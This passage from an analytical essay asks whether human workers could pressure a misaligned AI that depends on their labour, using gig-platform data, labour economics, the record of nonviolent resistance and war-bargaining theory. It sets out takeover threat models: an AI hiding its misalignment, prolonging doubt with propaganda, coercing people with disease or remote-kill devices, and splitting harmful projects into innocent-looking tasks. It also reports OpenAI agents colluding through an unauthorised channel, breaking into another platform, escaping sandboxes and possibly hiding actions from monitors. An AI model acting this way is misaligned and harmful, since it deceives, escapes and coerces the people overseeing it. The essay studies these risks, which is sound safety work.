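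Signs of fraud did not stop people from applying either. One listing offered $15 for opening a new email account and using it to register with a phone service, a pattern that Mehta and Deshkumar associate with the trade in fake accounts. People viewed it 841 times and sent 87 applications for 15 places. Although about nine in ten views led to no application, the requester still had almost six applicants for each place. Some of the applicants may not have realised what the accounts were for.

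The study is weak evidence about what a misaligned AI could do. The sample is a snapshot from a single day. It covers the site's first weeks, and more than half of its listings date from launch week. Listings that came through a software channel might not have come from an autonomous AI, since a person can write a script that posts jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, but they could not rule out a human operator. Most of the work was trivial, such as following an Instagram page, and workers could do more than 90 per cent of it remotely. People's willingness to do such work does not show that they would repair a substation for a stranger.

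Later figures show far more workers than jobs on the site. Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026) reports that by March it had more than 590,000 workers and 11,300 jobs (probably worker places again), and that one of its founders said 5,500 jobs had been completed. A reporter for WIRED cut his rate to $5 an hour and still heard nothing. The company went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in spring 2026. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* lists a team of three that collects training data for robotics companies and is experimenting with a laundromat managed by AI. By late 2026, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. That count does not show how many people have been paid, as Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out about a similar figure.

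*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), the most careful later study, found few listings that even claimed to come from an AI. It examined 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. Removing advertisements and other entries that offered no job left 779, of which 676 were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names, and nobody had verified the labels. Almost half of the 779 required some physical action, so by then the site was handling more of the work that an AI can't do for itself. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), Alexander Liteplo, the other founder, said that most listings still came from people who run or use agents.

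No other market is yet large enough to check these results against. YeckehZaare searched two of RentAHuman's rivals in May and found a single listing on one and none on the other. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, calls for studies across several platforms and over time before anyone generalises from RentAHuman.

### Whether leverage shrinks smoothly

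How much collective leverage people keep as machines take over depends on how the tasks fit together, so automating half of the tasks would not necessarily halve that leverage.

Suppose ten equal power stations supply one grid and can substitute for one another. If machines run nine of them and the staff of the tenth walk out, the AI loses a tenth of its electricity, though it may recover some of that by running the other nine harder. In this case, workers' leverage shrinks smoothly as machines take over more of the stations.

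No step in making a chip can substitute for another. If machines perform nine steps out of ten and the people who perform the tenth walk out, the factory produces nothing. Those people can stop production as completely as workers could when people performed all ten steps. They lose all of that leverage at once when the tenth step is automated.

The table compares the two cases. The case where half of the workers stop assumes that half stop at every task and that nobody covers for them.

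| Tasks automated | Substitutes: output lost if everyone stops | Substitutes: output lost if half stop | Essential tasks: output lost if everyone stops | Essential tasks: output lost if half stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Many real tasks lie between these extremes. Economists often model them by multiplying the inputs together, each raised to the power of its share in production. In such a model, output still falls to zero if everyone stops working, because one of the inputs is then zero, but machines can make up for most of a partial stoppage. If 90 per cent of the tasks are automated and half of the workers refuse to work, output falls by 1 − 0.5<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 7 per cent.

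Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of each job and a person to do the rest, which fits the case of essential tasks. If he is right, people could stop nearly everything until almost the end of the period of dependence, which he forecasts is decades away. His claim that the leftover tasks are scattered across the world strengthens the point. Suppose an AI relies on 1,000 separate sites, all essential, and has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping each one staffed this year. The chance that all of them stay staffed is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. An AI in that position would want spare workers, spare stocks and a second source for everything.

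But as fewer jobs remain, the AI can spend more on filling each one. If its industry produces $1 trillion a year and needs 10 million workers, that is $100,000 of output per worker. If it needs only 1,000 workers, the figure is $1 billion, and the AI could make all 1,000 rich or spend the same money on guards. A complete refusal would cause the same loss in both cases, but it would be much harder to bring about among the 1,000, unless their jobs require skills that few people have.

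### What economists say about small, essential groups

Economists call an employer's demand for workers a derived demand, because it comes from the demand for whatever the workers help to make. An AI would need copper miners only because it needed wiring, and wiring only because it needed electricity and computing. The miners' refusal to work couldn't set it back more than going without the copper would. While it had enough wire, the miners would have no leverage, however hard they were to replace.

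In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall set out when a small group of workers could raise its pay by refusing to work. His example was the plasterers on a building site. They do best if nobody else can plaster, if people badly want the house, and if plastering is a small part of its price, so that doubling their pay adds little to it. It also helps if the other trades would accept lower pay rather than stand idle.

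An AI's last human workers might seem to meet these conditions perfectly. The AI can't do without electricity, and the wages of a few technicians are a tiny part of its costs. John Hicks later showed why that is not enough. In a simple version of his result, where the other inputs are always available at the same price, the responsiveness of employment to pay is

*λ* = *κη* + (1 − *κ*)*σ*

Here *λ* is roughly the percentage by which employment falls when pay rises by 1 per cent, *κ* is the workers' share of total cost, *η* measures how readily buyers cut back on the product when its price rises, and *σ* measures how readily the employer can replace the workers with something else. When *κ* is very small, the first term is close to zero and *λ* depends almost entirely on *σ*.

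When workers account for 1 per cent of costs and make something that buyers hardly ever give up (*η* = 0.2), the number who lose their jobs after a pay rise depends mainly on how easily the employer can replace them. If replacing them is easy (*σ* = 5), *λ* is 4.95 and about half lose their jobs after a 10 per cent rise. If the employer can hardly replace them at all (*σ* = 0.1), *λ* is 0.1 and only about 1 per cent lose their jobs after the same rise, even though the AI needs electricity just as much in both cases.

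Hicks's formula describes companies that compete in a market and pay for labour, so it would not fit an AI that could threaten workers or print its own money in a country it controlled. The formula also considers only whether other inputs, such as machines, can replace workers. A group that machines can't replace still has little bargaining power if other people are waiting to take their jobs.

### Chips, power and mining

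Chip making comes closest to the case of essential tasks. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a serious mistake in any one can ruin it. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The skills are rare and often unwritten, so a fairly small number of people could stop the production of advanced chips, and the AI would struggle to replace them. But the AI could keep running on its existing chips for years, so a stoppage would hurt its growth long before it threatened its survival.

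Electricity workers vary in how much leverage they have. The staff of one gas plant have little if there is spare capacity, because other power stations can make up for the lost output. The crews who maintain the equipment that carries power to a particular data centre have strong collective leverage. If a large transformer fails and nobody will replace it, extra power stations don't help. The crews' refusal would take effect within days or weeks, because almost nobody stores electricity for longer. But many people would have to join in, since electrical skills are common compared with those in a chip factory. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries would avoid most of this pressure.

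How much a refusal by miners would matter depends on the material. The last human tasks at a mine may well be essential to running it, but the AI can often do without that mine. Many countries produce copper, scrap can replace some of it, and warehouses hold stocks, so the workers at a single copper mine could do little more than raise the price. The very pure quartz used for melting silicon comes largely from a small area around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. People there would have far more leverage than copper miners until the AI found another source, learned to purify ordinary quartz, or used up chip makers' stocks.

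These are judgements based on how the industries work. A proper measurement would record how much output each industry lost when particular workers were missing, and for how long. The three cases already suggest that the number of workers in an industry is a poor guide to their leverage. Mining employs far more people than advanced chip making, but most individual miners matter less to an AI than a technician who can repair one of ASML's machines.

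### When an AI can supply the skill

An AI that can direct people through an earpiece still needs just as many workers, but it can choose from far more people. Suppose it needs 4,000 people for a repair job that 5,000 trained technicians can do. If 1,001 of them refuse, it has too few workers. If it can talk any reasonably careful adult through the repair, and it can reach 5 million such people, 4,996,001 would have to refuse to leave it with too few.

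Lee expects AI to be able to get by with workers who follow its directions long before it can get by with robots alone. If he is right, AI might still need tens of millions of people when their skill stops protecting them.

Instruction can't replace every skill. An AI can tell a beginner which valve to turn, but welding well takes practice, and a beginner who needs six months of it can't fill in during an emergency. The AI also has to know how to do the job before it can teach it, and for many jobs the only people who know are the ones who might refuse.

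Companies are already paying people to record some of that knowledge. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, describes a firm called Shift that pays more than 35,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves at work so that developers can train robots. Most film housework, but one man in Turkey films himself repairing old aircraft engines in his garage. Shift paid out about $10 million in 2026, or less than $300 each. Mark Graham of the Oxford Internet Institute, who studies the hidden labour behind AI, said that competition between the firms selling such data pushes pay down and leaves the workers unable to bargain. The mechanic can refuse to make new recordings, but he can't take back the ones he has already made, which a company can copy as often as it likes.

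Highly qualified people can lose their leverage in the same way when a platform has enough of them. *Humans in the machine*, a Bianet article, describes a communications specialist it calls Victoria, whom a labour broker hired to help train a leading laboratory's models. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the number of people on the project tripled. Victoria concluded that the extra workers were there to make sure no task was left waiting. Although she was as skilled as before, somebody else would take any task she turned down.

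### Workers who do not know whom they serve

A worker can bargain with an AI only if she knows that it needs her. Someone who accepts $25 for an errand has compared the $25 with what else she could do that afternoon. If the errand is worth $1 million to the AI, she has no way of knowing that she could ask for more, or that she might want to refuse at any price.

Workers on RentAHuman may know little about who is hiring them or why. The site labelled 300 of the 303 listings in the February study as coming from a human, including all 99 that came through channels built for software. One account used three different names. Listings describe the immediate task but usually not its purpose. Several asked people to telephone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address. The call would look the same to the worker whether the answer was for updating a directory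 or planning a burglary.

People do such work without being told why. Pérez Colomé reports that somebody in Porto accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it. In Budapest, someone spent two hours holding up a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but an artist called Peter Weiler had offered the $70.

Requesters often want to know a lot about the worker. YeckehZaare found that requesters asked for proof of the worker's identity in 30.9 per cent of the eligible listings on 31 May, but nobody had verified the labels that showed workers what kind of requester they were dealing with.

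The law doesn't settle who the other party is either. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the contract has to belong to the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the platform. According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the client who set the agent to work responsible. That gives an unpaid worker somebody to pursue, but it does little to help a worker find out whose plan she is part of, because the client may be a front for the AI or may not know what the agent is doing.

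Accurate labels would therefore solve only part of the problem. If a misaligned AI persuaded a person to post its jobs, the label "human" would be true. Screening each job for danger could also fail, because an AI could divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends filters that check combinations of tasks, but a filter on one website can't detect the steps that an AI has posted on another.

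Most of the people an AI depends on will never use such a website. A technician at a power company knows who employs her, and she can bargain over pay without knowing which customers use the electricity. If the company can't replace her, she may win a higher wage from it. But she can't ask the AI for anything, such as a promise to leave people alone afterwards, unless she knows that it exists, that it wants something people should refuse, and that her work is keeping it going.

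She would also have to find the others. *Ghost work is taking over the world*, an article in Prospect, describes how people who do small online jobs struggle to organise because they have no shared workplace and don't know their colleagues. Some have partly managed it through forums and Turkopticon, a browser extension that lets workers exchange information about employers. Line crews and chip engineers would find it much easier to organise, since they share a workplace and know one another. The AI's unskilled helpers, scattered across many countries and taking instructions through an earpiece, might never learn how many of them there were.

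## Withholding work while it is still needed

Even if the technician found the others and they all wanted to stop, they would still have to choose which work to stop. People could refuse to run the data centres and power stations that a misaligned AI uses now, to make the chips it will need later, or to build the robots that would replace human workers. The entries in this table are judgements based on the earlier estimates of how long an AI could last without each kind of worker.

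| What people withhold | How soon it affects the AI | How many people it takes | Harm to the public | How easily people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Minutes if operators switch a site off; days to months if crews only stop making repairs | A few dozen at one site; thousands to close every large site | Online services fail; a wider power cut endangers hospitals and water supplies | Easily for a data centre; less easily for a whole grid |
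| New chips | Months if it wants to grow; years if it only wants to keep running | A few thousand with rare skills | Shortages of phones and computers within months | Slowly, because a restarted factory takes months to deliver |
| Robots | It loses nothing it already has, but it needs people for longer | Most robot builders in every large producing country, or fewer if they make an essential part | Small at first | Easily, but the AI does not get the lost time back |

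### Data centres and chips

A strike at a data centre works slowly, because the machines keep running until something breaks. An operator can stop the site within minutes by cutting the power, and electricity workers could do the same from outside by disconnecting its supply line. A general power strike would also cut off hospitals and water pumps, and the public would probably turn against it within days.

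Switching off an AI would not delete it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman pointed out that storing copies is easy because hard disks are cheap, but running them is harder. His example was a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fill 80 terabytes. The leading chips in 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so one running copy would need between 500 and 1,000 of them. People could stop such an AI from running by closing the large sites, but they would have to keep the sites closed or check everything that ran there afterwards.

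While an AI still needs large sites, people can easily find and close them, which is one of Shulman's reasons for expecting the AI to hide. People might not have this advantage for long, because Shulman expects AI systems to fit many of their abilities into smaller models. A model that only steers military equipment, for instance, doesn't need everything a general model learns from the internet.

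A chip strike would need far fewer people than a general strike, but an AI with several years of working chips could use that time to train replacement workers or find another supplier. The shortage would affect the public before it affected the AI, because the factories that make advanced AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. Restarting production would also be slow, since a long stoppage may spoil partly finished wafers.

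### Building the replacements

A power worker who stays on the job for another month keeps the AI running for that month, but she is just as hard to replace afterward. People who spend the month working in a robot factory, by contrast, bring everyone, themselves included, a month closer to losing their leverage.

A strike reverses this. If it removes a share *f* of robot-building capacity for *s* months, it delays self-sufficiency by

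*d* = *f* × *s*

If a twelve-month strike removes 80 per cent of capacity, the factories do 2.4 months' normal work in that year, so the AI becomes self-sufficient 9.6 months later than it otherwise would. If the strike removes 10 per cent, the delay is 1.2 months. These delays are the same when the number of robots is growing exponentially, provided the strike cuts the growth rate by the same share.

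Suppose it would take another five years to build enough robots to replace all human workers. If a strike removes 80 per cent of building capacity for the first year, 4.8 years of work will remain after that year instead of four. Power workers and miners who never went on strike will also keep their leverage for the extra 9.6 months.

A strike by robot builders would get weaker the longer they waited, because robot factories are among the first places where companies would put capable robots to work. A year-long strike that removes 80 per cent of capacity while people do most of the work might remove only 10 per cent a few years later, and would then cause 8.4 months less delay.

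The formula has limits:

- **Capacity is not the same as the number of strikers.** If the strikers make a part that every robot needs, a tenth of the workforce could stop nearly all production.
- **Other factories may take over the work.** AgiBot made a little over 40 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. If its factories stopped for a year and no other maker took its orders, the delay would be about five months. If its competitors took all of the orders, there would be no delay.
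- **Robot building has to be what the AI is waiting for.** Lee expects most of the wait to be for a good enough prototype. If factory workers stopped while engineers carried on designing one, their strike might delay nothing.

A delay matters more if the period of dependence would otherwise be short. In AI 2027, people go from building the first robot zones to being obsolete in about two years, so another 9.6 months would be a large gain. It would hardly matter if added to Lee's median of fifty years. To benefit in either case, people would have to use the extra time, for example to find out what the AI wants or to negotiate with it.

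Individual workers have little reason to start such a strike. If a million people build robots and each contributes equally, one person's year of work brings the AI's self-sufficiency about half a minute closer. She receives her full wage, while everyone shares the loss of that half-minute. People who sell recordings of their work to train robots face the same incentive.

A strike would also show a hidden AI that people suspected it, and could provoke it into acting early, so the strikers would need to prepare for that before striking.

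### What a refusal needs

Withholding work can succeed only if people notice the problem in time, agree on what is happening, act together and can endure the consequences. If each of these had an independent 70 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent. They are probably linked, because clear evidence would make it easier to agree and to act.

A misaligned AI can prevent a strike by hiding its misalignment, because workers who hear only good safety reports have no reason to walk out. If it stays hidden until robots can replace all human workers, it won't face a strike while it still needs them.

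People who do notice something may still disagree about it, as the committee in AI 2027 does. Shulman expects governments to face experts who contradict one another. In 2023 he gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton had left Google to warn freely that AI might destroy humanity, while LeCun dismissed such fears. An official who cared only about staying ahead of rival countries might prefer to listen to LeCun. Shulman hoped that research would bring more agreement by the time governments had to decide.

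A misaligned AI could prolong the argument by producing evidence for the reassuring side. Shulman does not think AI propaganda would be all-powerful, because people resist persuasion. But the AI would not need to convince everyone, since a few months of doubt would help it if robots were multiplying in the meantime.

A joint refusal to work becomes harder to maintain as it grows, because the AI gains more from each person or country that agrees to work for it. If nine of ten robot-making countries closed their factories, the tenth could ask for almost anything in return for keeping its own open, including technology that would put it ahead of the other nine. The AI could also use threats. Shulman describes an AI that spreads a deadly disease, has the treatment ready, and gives it only to those who surrender. Other governments would see that the countries that surrendered were surviving.

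The government of a large country could afford to replace strikers' lost wages. Paying a million strikers $40,000 a year each, which is what an American manual labourer earns, would cost $40 billion a year. Money would not protect the strikers from violence, though. Shulman mentions a scenario from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which people carry devices that an AI can use to kill them remotely. An AI that controlled such devices could end a strike as soon as it began.

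Society's reliance on AI is a more ordinary obstacle, and it exists even if the AI makes no threats. If hospitals, payment systems and food deliveries all run on the same AI, switching it off hurts the public first. As companies put the AI to more uses, a shutdown that would have been an inconvenience in the first year could become a disaster by the tenth. Meanwhile, robots reduce the AI's need for human workers.

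A shutdown takes fewer people than a robot strike, so it is easier to organise, but the public may find it much harder to bear. A robot strike does little immediate harm, but people in many countries would have to join it years before the robots looked dangerous, when they had the least evidence that anything was wrong.

### How unarmed movements have fared

The closest thing to a record of mass refusal comes from campaigns against governments. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria J. Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. They found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded far more often than violent ones.

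*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the record to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had begun and ended by then, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, compared with about 26 per cent of the violent ones. Outright success means the campaign brought down the government or won independence within a year of its peak. Another 16 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 12 per cent of violent ones had limited success. Nonviolent campaigns still did better after allowing for the type of government, its military strength and how harshly it responded.

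They did better largely because they were bigger and drew in more kinds of people, including people whose work the government needed. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. During Sudan's revolution of 2019, labour unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government. A strike by a small group with essential jobs can also work quickly. In February 2020, Hong Kong hospital workers walked out because the government would not close the border with mainland China, and the government then shut all but three border checkpoints.

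According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), authoritarian governments have almost always yielded when 3.5 per cent of the population took part in a campaign's peak event. That seems far more achievable than the 99.875 per cent who would have to refuse before an AI ran short of 10 million unskilled workers. But these campaigns win because soldiers, officials and business owners who see the crowds stop supporting the ruler, not because the participants withdraw their own labour.

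The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 per cent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34 per cent, compared with only 8 per cent for violent campaigns. In 2020, Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements for the decline. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Organisers relied too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes, which disrupt the economy more. They also organised online, where governments could watch them, and more of their movements had a violent fringe.

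More recently, in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth has given more weight to the explanation that opponents have become better at defeating mass movements of every kind. This is more worrying for anyone planning to resist an AI, because organisers can correct their own mistakes, but an AI that could watch billions of phones would be far better at suppression than any government so far. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure covers only movements for democracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 34 per cent.

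### Rulers who need fewer people

When soldiers refuse to shoot, their refusal matters because the ruler needs them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove that need. In their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, they point out that even dictators now rely on other people to keep power, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. If AI systems did those jobs, a ruler would have no human subordinates who could refuse.

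They are concerned with people who use AI to seize power, most likely heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies. They describe three ways AI could help them:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace officials with AI systems trained to obey him rather than the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to build an AI could make it serve him in ways that others would find hard to detect.
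- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have AI that plans strategy, designs weapons or breaks into computers better than anyone else's.

A coup of this kind could also help a misaligned AI take power for itself. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it while it did so.

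The argument implies that some kinds of refusal will stop working long before AI is self-sufficient. Software could replace many civil servants without new robots, and armed drones may be able to replace soldiers before anyone can build a machine that repairs a power line. People would then still have leverage as electricians and miners, but they would have lost their leverage as civil servants and soldiers, which is the kind that most often brought down governments. An AI that wanted to break a strike would also need to persuade fewer human guards.

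Even before that point, a misaligned AI differs from a dictator in ways that limit what we can infer from Chenoweth's figures. People know who the dictator is and can usually see what he has done. A movement that fails against him can try again ten years later, when he is old or the army is unhappy, but people who failed to stop an AI might not get a second attempt. A government that shoots its own citizens may also lose allies and foreign aid, whereas an AI that shot people would lose only what they produced or what others withheld in protest.

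Some of the differences favour people. A dictator starts with an army, police and supporters who profit from his rule, while a misaligned AI may at first have none of these and run on machines somebody else owns. A movement against a dictator also has to persuade people who would lose money or status if he fell. If an AI clearly threatened everybody, even its own operators would have a strong reason to help switch it off. The historical success rates therefore do not give a probability of stopping an AI, but they do support the idea that refusal works best when it spreads to people the opponent cannot easily replace.

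### OpenAI's training pauses

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced systems after they misbehaved. The first pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed new safeguards to that incident and to early signs that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

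For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release while it improved its monitoring and isolated its training systems more securely. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company said the work came at "great cost" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

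The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

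These pauses are evidence that a developer can notice misconduct and withdraw resources from its own AI, even when that delays a valuable product. They are only partly comparable to a strike, because managers made the decision and no group of workers had to organise. OpenAI also kept working on customer products during the pauses, so the public lost very little. Switching off an AI that millions of people used every day would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to act.

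The company also knew that something had gone wrong. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into another organisation's systems in July and that its own monitoring caught the September model. It adds that OpenAI can now stop a model within 35 seconds of deciding to. Nobody would have a reason to stop an AI that had hidden successfully, so the pauses do not show that people could stop one.

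Agents may have been able to hide their activity more easily than OpenAI realised. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI says its own tests found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from its monitors.

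Neither pause became a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI developer, said that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public.

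Anthropic has since delayed training without waiting for an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

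If one company pauses and its rivals do not, the world's most advanced AI may arrive almost as soon as it would have otherwise. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's faster pace. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers stop at a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. The companies had not agreed to any limit at the time. He suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame points out that each laboratory uses different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score.

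## Bargaining for protection that lasts after the need ends

People who could stop a misaligned AI's work might do better to bargain with it. They could offer several more years of labour if the AI promised to leave them alone and give them enough to live on after machines had taken over the work, and they could threaten to strike if it refused. Such a deal could suit both sides, because a fight would do both great harm. But people would depend on the promise most after they had lost the power to punish the AI for breaking it.

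This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because both sides know that one of them will later be strong enough to break it. Much of the theory comes from the study of war.

### Why a growing power cannot promise restraint

War destroys so much that rival states could nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that nobody can make them keep a settlement. He compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever gets shot has no chance to retaliate.

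The problem is worse when one side is growing stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a simple model of this, which the following example adapts to an AI and its workers using invented numbers. Suppose everything the two sides could share is worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it and leave the rest to the winner. If the AI has a 40 per cent chance of winning today, a fight is worth 32 to the AI and 48 to people. Both would prefer a permanent split of 40 for the AI and 60 for people.

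Now suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent once robots can replace its workers. A fight will then be worth 72 to it, so it will no longer accept 40. People who wait can expect 28 at most, so they would do better to fight now, which is worth 48 to them. (This ignores whatever they would receive before the change.) Even 28 may be too high, because it assumes that a later fight would still destroy a fifth of everything. If the AI could defeat people while destroying almost nothing, they could expect only about 10.

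Powell shows that bargains break down when the stronger side's gain from the shift in power is larger than what peace saves. In this example the AI gains 40 and peace saves 20. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening side does better to fight early when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of everything that a fight destroys. When a fight would destroy a fifth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. When it would destroy half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. A very destructive conflict therefore gives people a reason to accept a bad peace.

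This can happen even if neither side misjudges the other. Fearon stresses that the weakening side may attack even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would clearly have had no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. People would also be unsure what a misaligned AI wanted, and Fearon notes that such uncertainty can make a commitment problem worse.

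If power shifts slowly, the side that is gaining can hand over enough each year to make waiting worthwhile for the other side. This is less likely when the remaining human tasks are all essential, because workers then lose their leverage all at once.

People could also bargain away their own strength. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. An AI that asked for robot factories in return for good treatment would be making a similar request. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the sides never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, and the weaker side gives way a little at a time. People might likewise accept every new batch of robots because no single batch was worth a fight.

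### A promise worth 400

Suppose that human labour is worth 100 a year to the AI for five more years, after which robots can do everything. Suppose too that both sides use a discount rate of 5 per cent, so that 105 next year is worth the same to them as 100 now. The five years of labour are then worth

100 × (1 − 1.05<sup>−5</sup>) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 433

The AI would lose that much in a full stoppage. To avoid one, it promises people 20 a year for ever, which is worth 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400. If it paid in full, it would keep only 33 of the value of their work. But only the first five payments, worth 87, fall due while people can still punish the AI for not paying. Whether people receive the other 313 depends on what the AI chooses to do when it no longer needs anyone.

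The AI's reason to keep the whole promise disappears even sooner, as the values in this table show.

| Years since the deal | Value of the labour still to come | Value of the payments still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 433 | 400 |
| 1 | 355 | 400 |
| 2 | 272 | 400 |
| 3 | 186 | 400 |
| 4 | 95 | 400 |
| 5 | 0 | 400 |

From the end of the first year, the AI would save more by abandoning the promise than it would lose if everyone stopped work. It would do even better by saying nothing, paying 20 a year until the robots were ready, and then ending the payments. It would get labour worth 433 for 87.

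The share of the promise that people can enforce depends heavily on how long the AI needs them. If it needed them for ten years, Cotra's median, payments worth 154 out of 400 would fall due while it still needed them. If it needed them for fifty years, Lee's median, the figure would be 365. The higher figure looks reassuring partly because discounting shrinks distant losses. People alive in year 51 would be as unprotected as those alive in year six of the shorter case.

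### Two theories of temporary power

During the nineteenth century, Britain's rulers extended the vote in stages to most men. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain such reforms as a solution to a commitment problem. In their model, the poor can threaten revolution only occasionally, for instance during a slump. A frightened government could promise to spend more on them, but it would have little reason to keep that promise once the danger had passed. The vote is harder to take back than extra spending because it changes who decides on taxes and spending, so the poor can keep some influence after the threat has passed.

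A threat of revolt that returns often may win less democracy than one that returns rarely. Suppose rulers pay the poor 100 in any year when a revolt is possible and nothing in other years. If revolts are possible every second year on average, the poor can expect 100 now and about 50 a year afterwards, which is worth 1,100 at a 5 per cent discount rate. If revolts are possible one year in ten, they can expect only 300. If a revolution would be worth 500 to them, the payments are enough to prevent it in the first case, but in the second the rulers must also offer the vote. Workers whom an AI will soon replace are worse off than either group, because their threat will not return and they can count on only the 100.

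Applied to AI, this theory predicts that people will gain little lasting protection by asking for money, and more by obtaining power over later decisions, such as control of the robot factories. The weakness of this comparison is that governments still needed voters' labor, taxes and military service after granting them the vote, and voters could revolt again if a government cancelled elections. If an AI ran the police and the army, people could vote against it without being able to remove it.

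The economist Raymond Vernon described a less hopeful pattern in foreign investment, now known as the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a copper mine may offer a foreign company low taxes because it lacks the money and skill to build one. Once the mine is open, the company can't move it, and the government can raise the company's taxes or seize the mine. Workers who build robots for an AI are in the company's position, because what they have built stays with the AI. On this theory, their terms will be best before building starts and get worse with every factory they finish.

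Investors have some ways to protect themselves. A company can keep better terms if the government still needs something from it, such as new technology or access to foreign buyers. It can also build in stages and hold back each one until the government has honoured its earlier promises. People could deliver robots in batches in the same way. But they would have nothing left to withhold after the last batch, and an AI whose robots could build more robots might not need the last few batches.

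Vernon's pattern is the better guide to what would happen by default, because an AI would much rather give people income it could later cut off than control it could not easily take back. People would have to insist on that control, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's account.

### The dockworkers' agreement of 1960

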